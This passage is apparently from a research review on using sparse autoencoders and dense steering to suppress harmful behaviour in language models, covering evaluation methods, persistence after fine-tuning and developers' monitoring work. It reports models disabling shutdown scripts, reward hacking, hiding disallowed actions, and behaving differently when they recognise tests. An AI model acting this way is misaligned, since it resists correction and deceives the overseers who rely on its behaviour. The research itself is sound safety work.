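The persona vector had the more serious side effects. It made the model learn the narrow task less well and, in a separate experiment, disrupted reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. A small Qwen model reached 90.7% accuracy on maths problems after ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 38.3% when the researchers added the persona vector at the strength used in their main tests. Mixing in 5% harmless examples gave 91.3%. The vector caused no such problem in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

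Results for dense steering after training also vary. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested models from four families after training on insecure code. Subtracting a difference-in-means vector reduced the rate of unwanted code in other answers by 21 to 51 percentage points, but this is a narrower measure than malicious advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Two methods of steering with a dense honesty vector lowered it only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

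Persona vectors are less useful than SAEs for finding an unexpected cause, because the developer has to name a trait before computing its vector. Someone looking for "evil" might not think to check for sarcasm or a weakened assistant role, which OpenAI found by reading SAE features. Relatives of the SAE can also help. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) learns features from two models together and found one that controlled misalignment, although turning the feature up was more effective at causing misalignment than turning it down was at suppressing it.

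Once developers have identified a trait, they can look for the training examples responsible. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to find data that would produce a particular character. The paper itself combines such vectors with gradients to trace the data more accurately. SAE features can also be used to select data. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) filtered out examples whose features lay close to toxic ones. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) instead trained a filter to use signals in the content of the data. On UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, this filter gave the smallest increase in misalignment on a multiple-choice test for all four models, tying with a simpler classifier on one. The comparison included randomly discarding half the data, which helps to show that the benefit came from choosing the right examples, but it did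 not include a filter based on SAE features.

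## What makes a comparison fair, and whether suppression lasts

Differences in models and graders make these methods hard to rank. Even on a single model, which method performs best can change with how strongly researchers apply each one, which layers they edit, or what they count as a success.

### A result that reversed

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, compared SAE edits with dense steering under several sets of rules. Their main experiments weakened a chat model's refusals, the opposite of removing a harmful behaviour, so they are relevant here mainly for what they show about method. The target rate was the share of test prompts that received an answer both coherent and unsafe, according to Llama Guard. The size of an edit was the change it made to an activation, relative to the activation's length.

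On Gemma 2 9B, the two methods did about equally well when the researchers chose settings with similar target rates. The remaining differences were at most 1.5 percentage points and could have been due to chance. When the researchers instead chose settings with edits of equal size, the SAE was ahead by 7 to 10 points. It seemed to achieve more per unit of change, which is what people usually mean when they call SAE edits precise.

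However, the SAE edit acted at one layer, while the dense edit of the same total size was spread over all 42 layers and so changed each only slightly. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the comparison with dense steering at the SAE's layer alone, both with and without restricting it to the directions available to the SAE edit. The table gives the SAE's target rate minus that of each dense baseline, in percentage points.

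| Size of edit | Dense, all layers | Dense, same layer | Dense, same layer, SAE's directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| About 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| About 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

At the largest size, the SAE edit reached a target rate of 20.9%, compared with 49.6% for dense steering at the same layer, and it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, by 12 points more. Most of the SAE's deficit remained when dense steering could use only the SAE's directions, so at that size the SAE lost mainly because of how it used its directions, and less because it lacked the right ones.

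For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, the researchers ran only the all-layer baseline. The SAE's lead was much larger on these models, at 30 to 38 points on Llama. They attribute the Llama result to the model itself, because dense steering barely worked even when they made it much stronger, but they strengthened only the all-layer version. On Gemma 2 9B, switching to the same-layer baseline changed the gap by 35 points at the largest edit size, and a similar change would erase nearly all of the SAE's lead on Llama. Nobody knows yet whether the SAE would win a fair comparison on either model. This objection doesn't apply to the jailbreak defence by Assogba and colleagues, because their difference-in-means baseline acted at the same layer as the SAE edit.

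Equal edit size is also an odd standard for a practical comparison. A developer cares how much of the behaviour remains and what else the model has lost, but has no direct reason to care how far an activation moves. Luo and colleagues accept that edit size is only a proxy for precision.

### Adding refusal

Luo and colleagues separately tested making Gemma 2 9B refuse more, which is closer to what a developer would want. They compared turning up refusal features with adding a dense refusal direction. The figures below are percentages, interpolated between the strengths they tested.

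| Edit | Size | Harmful requests answered | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.8 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| Dense | 0.30 | 29.1 | 67.5 | 68.2 |
| Dense | 0.47 | 14.2 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| SAE | 0.24 | 17.3 | 51.3 | 63.3 |
| SAE | 0.47 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 42.4 |

At equal size, the SAE edit stopped more harmful answers, but the dense edit could be made larger with almost no loss of ability. At size 0.47, the dense edit stopped slightly more harmful answers than the SAE edit did at 0.24, and the model's maths score was 16 points higher. The SAE edit's loss of ability resembles what O'Brien and colleagues saw when they clamped refusal features in Phi-3 Mini. The comparison leaves out how often each method made the model refuse harmless requests.

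Luo and colleagues conclude that SAE edits remove a behaviour more precisely, while dense steering is better for adding one. Their evidence about adding behaviours is good, at least for refusal in this model. Their conclusion about removal is hard to reconcile with their own same-layer results, in which the SAE edit did worse at removal too.

### Who judges the output

On Gemma 2 2B, the result depended almost entirely on the judge. Llama Guard counted 47.7% of the answers under one SAE edit as successes. A second classifier, which checks whether an answer carries out the harmful request, counted 0.8%. These answers had already passed an automatic coherence check, so they were not plain gibberish. Most apparently sounded unsafe without doing what the prompt asked. SAE edits also badly damaged the model, with GSM8K scores 44 to 50 points lower than under dense edits of the same size.

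The two judges' figures were much closer for the same model under dense steering, at 42.3% and 36.3%. They also nearly matched for SAE edits on Llama, with prompts from the same source. The disagreement was therefore specific to the SAE edit's effect on the small model's text. Researchers who used only Llama Guard as a judge would have reported a success.

Broken text caused a different error on the 9B model. Under the strongest SAE edit, only 31% of answers were coherent, and Llama Guard labelled some of the incoherent ones unsafe. A person read 30 of these and found nothing meaningful in any of them. The same person judged 25 of 30 coherent answers from a weaker SAE edit to be harmful. The sample was small and had only one reader, but the result supports checking answers for coherence before counting them.

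Simple coherence checks can miss broken text. The one in this study looked at length, word variety, the proportion of letters and repeated phrases. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes an edit to three SAE features that reduced every kind of answer to placeholder text. A pattern-matching check flagged only 4.2% of those answers. Their average negative log probability, a measure of how unexpected the text is, was 4.4 times the normal level and would have revealed the problem.

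Language models make similar mistakes when they judge dense steering. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), for example, Gemma 2 9B was asked whether it would accept being changed. Under strong steering, it repeated "What's gonna make it even better?", and the judge still rated the reply as showing willingness to be changed. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a judge credited a model with expressing the concept "evil" when it had only produced words such as "cold" and "sad". *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes earlier evidence that safety judges become less reliable on answers produced by jailbreaks or by unfamiliar models, and a steered model is unfamiliar in much the same way.

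*Genesis Steering* (2026) shows a better procedure. Its judge can label an answer as gibberish, and such answers never count as successful jailbreaks. The researchers then compared the judge with a separate classifier on 45,200 answers. The two agreed on 94.9% of them, although that figure alone would be misleading. The judge called 10.0% of the answers harmful and the classifier 11.5%, so two judges guessing at those rates would still agree about 80.8% of the time, mostly by both saying no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

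kappa = (94.9 − 80.8) / (100 − 80.8) ≈ 0.73

The paper gives 0.74, calculated from unrounded figures. For the SAE edit on Gemma 2 2B, the kappa between the two judges was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

### What equal strength means

AxBench tuned each method's strength separately, whereas the refusal experiments on Gemma 2 9B used edits of the same size for each method. Edits of the same size can still affect the output very differently.

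Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match edits by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral prompts. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the original probability of token t, q(t) is its probability after the edit, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the edit changes nothing, the result is zero. For a small edit of length c along a direction v of length 1,

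KL ≈ ½ c² (vᵀFv)

where the matrix F records how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the activation. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.2 for one direction and 0.8 for another. An edit of length 1 along the first gives a KL of 0.1, and along the second it gives 0.4. To bring the second down to 0.1, a researcher would have to halve its length.

*SteerCheck* applies this rule to dense steering against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. The steering vector beat random directions, which is a common test of whether a vector works. But random directions with the same KL produced 26.5% of its effect on average, and directions that only partly resembled it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, produced 73%. Beating random directions shows that direction matters, but many other directions might have worked nearly as well. The same caution applies to SAE studies that use only random directions as a control.

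*SteerCheck* also tested whether steering made models more truthful or just more argumentative. The researchers gave Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite the same facts twice, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right, and scored the responses in two ways. In all four combinations of model and score, steering helped the model hold on to the fact against a mistaken user. In three of them, it also made the model less likely to support a correct user. This second effect would not show up in a study of sycophancy that included only mistaken users.

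The choice between length and KL can also change how two SAE edits compare. An SAE's features can usually reproduce an activation with more than one set of strengths. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the strengths from the SAE's encoder as a reference and compared edits built from alternative sets. They tested the edits on subject-verb agreement. After a singular subject, a model prefers "is", and transferring certain features from a plural version of the sentence can make it prefer "are".

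On 304 new test cases with Llama 3.1 8B, the reference edit changed the verb to the intended one in 175. When the researchers scaled the alternative edits to the same total length, 11 of those changes disappeared and a new one appeared. When they scaled them to the same KL divergence, the alternative edits agreed with the reference in every case. A researcher who matched by length might have concluded that the alternative strengths were slightly worse, when the edits were only slightly too weak.

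In a small test with "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token, rather than scaling by KL, brought the edits closest to the reference. Scaling by KL also requires the model's output on the case being tested, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it for diagnosis. Their study compares SAE edits only with each other and involves no harmful behaviour, so it does not test whether SAEs beat dense steering.

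An average over matched cases can also mislead, because it can leave out the hardest ones. In one of the pronoun tests, the researchers could find a matching strength for only 16 of 40 cases. When they searched a wider range of strengths across their experiments, the newly matched cases generally showed larger disagreements than the earlier ones.

### Predicting side effects

A fair test has to measure side effects after steering, which takes a lot of computation if a developer has thousands of candidate features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, by Evan Duan, examines whether easily computed statistics can narrow the choice first. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is whether a feature pushes the output in the same direction in different contexts. Collateral spread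 is how many other features change at a later layer, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

The predictions used properties of each feature that can be measured without steering, such as how close its direction is to those of other features, which features it fires with, and how directly it affects the vocabulary. In all four models, the predictions ranked features better than firing frequency or activation strength did. The rank correlation between the predictions and the measured number of other features disturbed, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.56 in GPT-2 Small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

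Duan then used the predictions to pick groups of clean and messy features and steered both on new text. On Llama, the clean group had about a quarter less collateral spread but was no more stable. On Pythia, it was more stable, with no clear change in spread. On GPT-2, it did better on both measures, while on Gemma it had only slightly less spread. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the predictions for each model and SAE.

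These results could save some work, but they cannot replace a test of the finished edit. Duan added a small fixed amount of each feature at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, whereas suppressing a harmful behaviour may require a much larger edit on every token. A change in later features is also an indirect sign of damage, and Duan did not measure lost accuracy or fluency. Standard benchmarks can miss damage too. When Luo and colleagues ablated a large random set of features in Gemma 2 9B, the model's MMLU score fell by about one point, while its GSM8K score fell from 70% to 38%.

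### What to match

A comparison between an SAE and a simpler method should match:

- the layers at which the two edits act
- their strength, preferably by choosing settings that suppress the behaviour equally and then comparing side effects
- the examples and the amount of tuning that each method receives
- the test cases, including harmless ones and any for which no matching strength exists
- the judges, with at least two of them, a separate label for broken text, and a sample read by people

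### Whether suppression lasts

Even if an SAE edit wins such a test, anyone who holds the weights can switch it off. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their own unlearning method. A company that runs a model on its own servers can accept this, and may even prefer an edit that it can adjust or withdraw without retraining.

Controlling the weights is not enough to remove a behaviour, either. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that suppressed behaviour could still be recovered with the SAE edit in place.

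A change to the weights is at least included in every copy of the model. This is why Ashuach and colleagues used SAE features to guide fine-tuning instead of editing activations at run time. *Steer2Edit* (2026) adds a practical reason: run-time edits complicate the standard software for serving models, especially when it handles many requests in parallel. Its method converts steering vectors into edits to components of the model, which then runs without run-time edits.

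People often fine-tune a model after they receive it, though, and that can bring a suppressed behaviour back by accident. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this on five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built dense steering into the weights, in one case to reduce refusals and in another to shorten answers, and then trained the models further on ordinary data. They calculated how much of the effect survived as

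preservation = (original rate − rate after training) / (original rate − rate after the edit)

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, originally refused 96% of harmful requests, then 1% after the edit and 51% after fine-tuning on general instructions. The edit's preservation was therefore (96 − 51) / (96 − 1), or 0.47. On average, the edit against refusal lost 69% of its effect in this kind of training, even though only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. In a setup that used reinforcement learning, it lost 2%. The two setups used different data, so the difference may not come from the training method.

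The edit that shortened answers lasted better on average. After fine-tuning on the same instructions, the three Llama models kept all of the effect, but Qwen3 14B kept 29% and SOLAR 10.7B kept none.

Yet on average, training restored only 0.4% of what the edits had removed from the weights. The models had learned another way to produce the old behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw something similar when misalignment returned through features that their penalty did not cover.

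Glass and colleagues used dense directions, and the behaviour that came back was refusal, which developers had deliberately trained into these models. A harmful habit might return less easily, particularly if the new data never reinforces it. But a developer could not confirm this by checking that the edit is still in the weights, so anyone who fine-tunes an edited model has to test its behaviour again.

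## What AI developers have done with the methods

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team have all published work that applies SAEs to their own models. In some of this work, researchers use features to find out why a model behaves as it does. In other work, they watch for signs of trouble while a model trains or runs. Developers have also edited features during testing to see how a model would act without a particular belief. Few of their reports describe anything close to removing a harmful behaviour from a model that people use.

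### Google DeepMind's test of detection

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on SAEs, then looked for a practical task on which SAEs might beat simpler tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose detecting harmful intent in prompts. An ordinary linear probe can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples it is trained on. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to pick up fewer of these differences, and so to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

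They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks. They also made harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as requests to count the words in a harmful request. The training data contained four jailbreaks and two types of these dangerous-looking prompts. The final test used two other jailbreaks, two other types of dangerous-looking prompts, and prompts from different collections. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the final test.

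A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the final test. A probe given only the SAE's reconstruction scored within 0.002 of the first probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. If that gap is in AUROC, the second probe would rank a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one about 5% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for the first. Training the SAE further on chats narrowed the gap only to 0.039. The information the SAE lost therefore mattered most for detecting new attacks, which developers most need to catch.

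The SAE was more useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated Alpaca from the harmful examples responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while every harmful example was an instruction. The researchers corrected such differences before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. They might not have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, although they point out that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the text that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

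That parallel study was much larger, with 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much a developer would gain by adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary classifiers and choosing the best method on validation data. They made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class rare, flipping up to half the labels or testing on a different kind of text. Adding SAE probes gave no consistent gain under any of these conditions. When the researchers combined features from all the tokens in a text, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time instead of 2.2%, but the ordinary probes in that comparison used only the last token. Against a probe that could also use the whole text, SAE probes won 8.7% of the time.

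Both studies test detection, so they are only indirect evidence about suppression. Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or the SAE may have missed some of those concepts or blurred them together. A commenter under their post objected that they had used a human definition of harmful intent, whereas the SAE might have found the model's own, slightly different version. The commenter suggested predicting whether the model would refuse instead. That would have been a better guide to suppression, which aims to change what the model does.

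### Why the team moved away from SAEs

Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that they were giving SAE research lower priority. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave fuller reasons in an exchange that Marks copied into the comments. Nanda said the probing result alone would not have persuaded him. Other practical uses had failed too, including unlearning, and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, had worked on the study in which Farrell and colleagues clamped biology features. Nanda also cited defects in SAEs, such as missing features and features that fail to fire when they should. The few successes seemed to him niche or limited to discovery. Marks accepted many of these reasons but thought some counted against interpretability as a whole.

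By December 2025 the team considered SAEs a powerful tool for finding things that researchers did not know to look for, but recommended building a dataset instead when researchers already know what they want to study (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In a talk given at the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs had done worse than steering vectors and linear probes at detecting or manipulating a known concept. Both points apply to developers who want to suppress a known harm. The team does mention a counterexample from detection, in which Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs made better classifiers of personal data, though not when all the text was in English.

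The team now recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned that the model would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown mattered more. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The same fix may not work on every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction. Still, the added instruction stopped an alarming behaviour in a large commercial model with very little effort, and any SAE edit for the same purpose would have to improve on it.

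### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used steering to examine the model's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested. In one set of 100 invented scenarios, Claude could do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files while nobody was logging deletions. It never took the harmful action, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it mentioned that it might be in a test.

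Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety document published with the model, describes how researchers first used an SAE to find features whose strength on tests had changed between an early version of the model and the final one. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety had become stronger. Features for "mystical" and often harmful AI characters, and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs, had weakened. Anthropic took the weakening of the second group as a sign that the model had really improved.

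The researchers then steered against 14 directions and measured the effect of each. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had become stronger. The other four were dense vectors, each computed from a single pair of prompts. For one, the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". This is a difference-in-means vector with one example on each side.

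Steering against any of the 14 directions made Claude mention tests less often. With some directions, Claude also began to take harmful actions, in at most 8 or 9 of the 100 scenarios and usually in five or fewer. Steering against ten random SAE features of the same length had a smaller effect on how often Claude mentioned tests and led to no harmful actions. This is good evidence that the chosen SAE features did more than disturb the model, but weaker evidence about the dense vectors, because the researchers had not matched their lengths to those of the random features.

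The effect was smaller in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, harmful actions rose from zero to one or a few. In a test of financial crime, harmful actions stayed at zero whatever the researchers suppressed. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took harmful actions in more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios without steering, so evaluation awareness does not seem to explain all of the newer model's good behaviour.

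Anthropic acknowledges that the directions might also have represented ethical behaviour, in which case the steering could have caused the misconduct it seemed to reveal. The researchers thought this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the text that activated the features was about good or bad conduct. In one conversation where they suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, Claude wrote that it was violating a data policy and then used the forbidden data anyway. It may have done so because it no longer represented the situation as a test, or because the steering had weakened its restraint.

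### Whether simple steering won

Nanda and colleagues cite this work as a success for simple steering. They write that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, and that SAEs did not beat it despite years of research. In the talk, Nanda mentioned only the simple vector. Anthropic describes a larger role for the SAE. In a separate set of 50 automated audits, in which another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour, at least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour: the SAE feature for "fake or suspicious content" and the vector for fictional versus real scenarios. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, an outside researcher's comments on the experiments, also describes both kinds of direction as effective.

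The experiments were not designed to rank the two methods. The researchers scaled all the SAE features to the same length, but multiplied the dense vectors by a common factor, which left their lengths unequal. They also tuned the steering strengths by hand. The highest rate of harmful actions was the maximum across 14 directions on only 100 scenarios, so a small lead for one direction could easily be due to chance.

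The weaker claim, that SAEs did not clearly beat steering, does fit Anthropic's results. This matters in practice because anyone with access to the activations can compute a steering vector from two short prompts, whereas an SAE requires a costly training run. The SAE was mainly useful for drawing attention to what had changed during training. The suppression experiments lacked the simplest baseline, a prompt assuring Claude that the scenario was real.

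The edits also provide limited evidence about harm reduction because of their purpose. Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness to expose bad behaviour during testing, and the steered model behaved worse than the ordinary one, so such an edit would be unsuitable for a model that people use.

### Monitoring later models

Evaluation awareness remained in later models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what researchers usually fear. A developer who suppresses evaluation awareness therefore can't assume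 that the misbehaviour rate measured afterwards is the model's true rate.

Anthropic has also used SAE features to monitor training. According to *Section 4b*, part of a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers built an automated system that periodically checked samples of the model's training transcripts, using features for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, gives an example from an early version of the model, in which features for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware fired as the model used a trick it called "sneaky". To measure evaluation awareness, however, Anthropic used vectors from contrasting prompts, which fits Nanda's advice to use simple directions for concepts that researchers can already name.

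Newer tools do some of the same work without SAEs. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one of them, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. One part turns an activation into a written description, and another reconstructs the activation from that text. Training rewards both parts for accurate reconstructions. A person can then read sentences instead of a list of active features.

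Anthropic used this tool when testing Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, Claude learned that an engineer was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude refused to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a possible test, but descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". By this measure, the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* puts the rate in ordinary use at 4%, so the lowest of those figures may be little more than noise. The same review reports that the tool helped trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to malformed training data. A developer can fix that kind of fault by correcting the data, without editing activations.

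Another alternative is the Jacobian lens, which uses gradients to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version still needs only one linear map per layer.

This change in tools reflects a change in aims. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team had long tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, which is also the main idea behind SAEs. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misbehaviour that models do not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted acts. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude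 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But a monitor only detects a problem, so someone still has to block the answer or retrain the model. The harmful tendency stays in the model until someone retrains it.

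OpenAI has made similar plans with outside help. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One is Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse its models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

### Whether anyone has removed a harm

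None of these projects is a confirmed case of a developer using an SAE to remove harmful behaviour from a released model. The table sorts the main uses of SAEs by purpose.

| Developer | Model | What the SAE was for | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 9B | Finding flaws in a probe's training data | Discovery |
| OpenAI | Copies of GPT-4o trained on bad examples | Finding the toxic persona feature | Discovery |
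| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Finding concepts that changed during training | Discovery |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Suppressing evaluation awareness | Testing |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Checking training transcripts for signs of misbehaviour | Monitoring |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Research versions of several open models | Guiding fine-tuning against language switching | Closest to removal |

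The Qwen team's method comes closest to removing a behaviour from the model itself, because it changes the weights and requires no edits while the model runs. However, in the published experiments the team fine-tuned base models for research, which is not evidence that Qwen trained its released chat models this way. The behaviour targeted, switching languages, is also more of a nuisance than a harm. OpenAI used SAE features to suppress misaligned answers, but in models that its researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

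This evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries or parts of two later cards, research from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Qwen team, and a report of Goodfire's plans at OpenAI. Other system cards from 2025 and 2026 may describe a developer removing a harmful behaviour. A company could also have used an SAE in training without announcing it, since developers rarely publish everything they did to a commercial model.

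Developers also choose which results to publish, and outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's steering experiments because the model's weights and SAE are private. Google DeepMind's probing result is easier to trust because Gemma and its original SAEs are public, and because the result was unfavourable to a method the team had already invested in.

Differences in model size also make the comparison harder. Most of the careful tests of suppression used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, while developers' reports often concern much larger ones. A larger model might follow a corrective prompt more reliably, which would make an SAE less useful, or it might have cleaner features that are easier to edit. Anthropic's experiment showed that editing SAE features can change how a large commercial model behaves. To test whether such edits can make the model safer, a developer would need to report how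 often the harm occurred before and after the edit, and the results of a good prompt, a dense vector and ordinary retraining on the same model.
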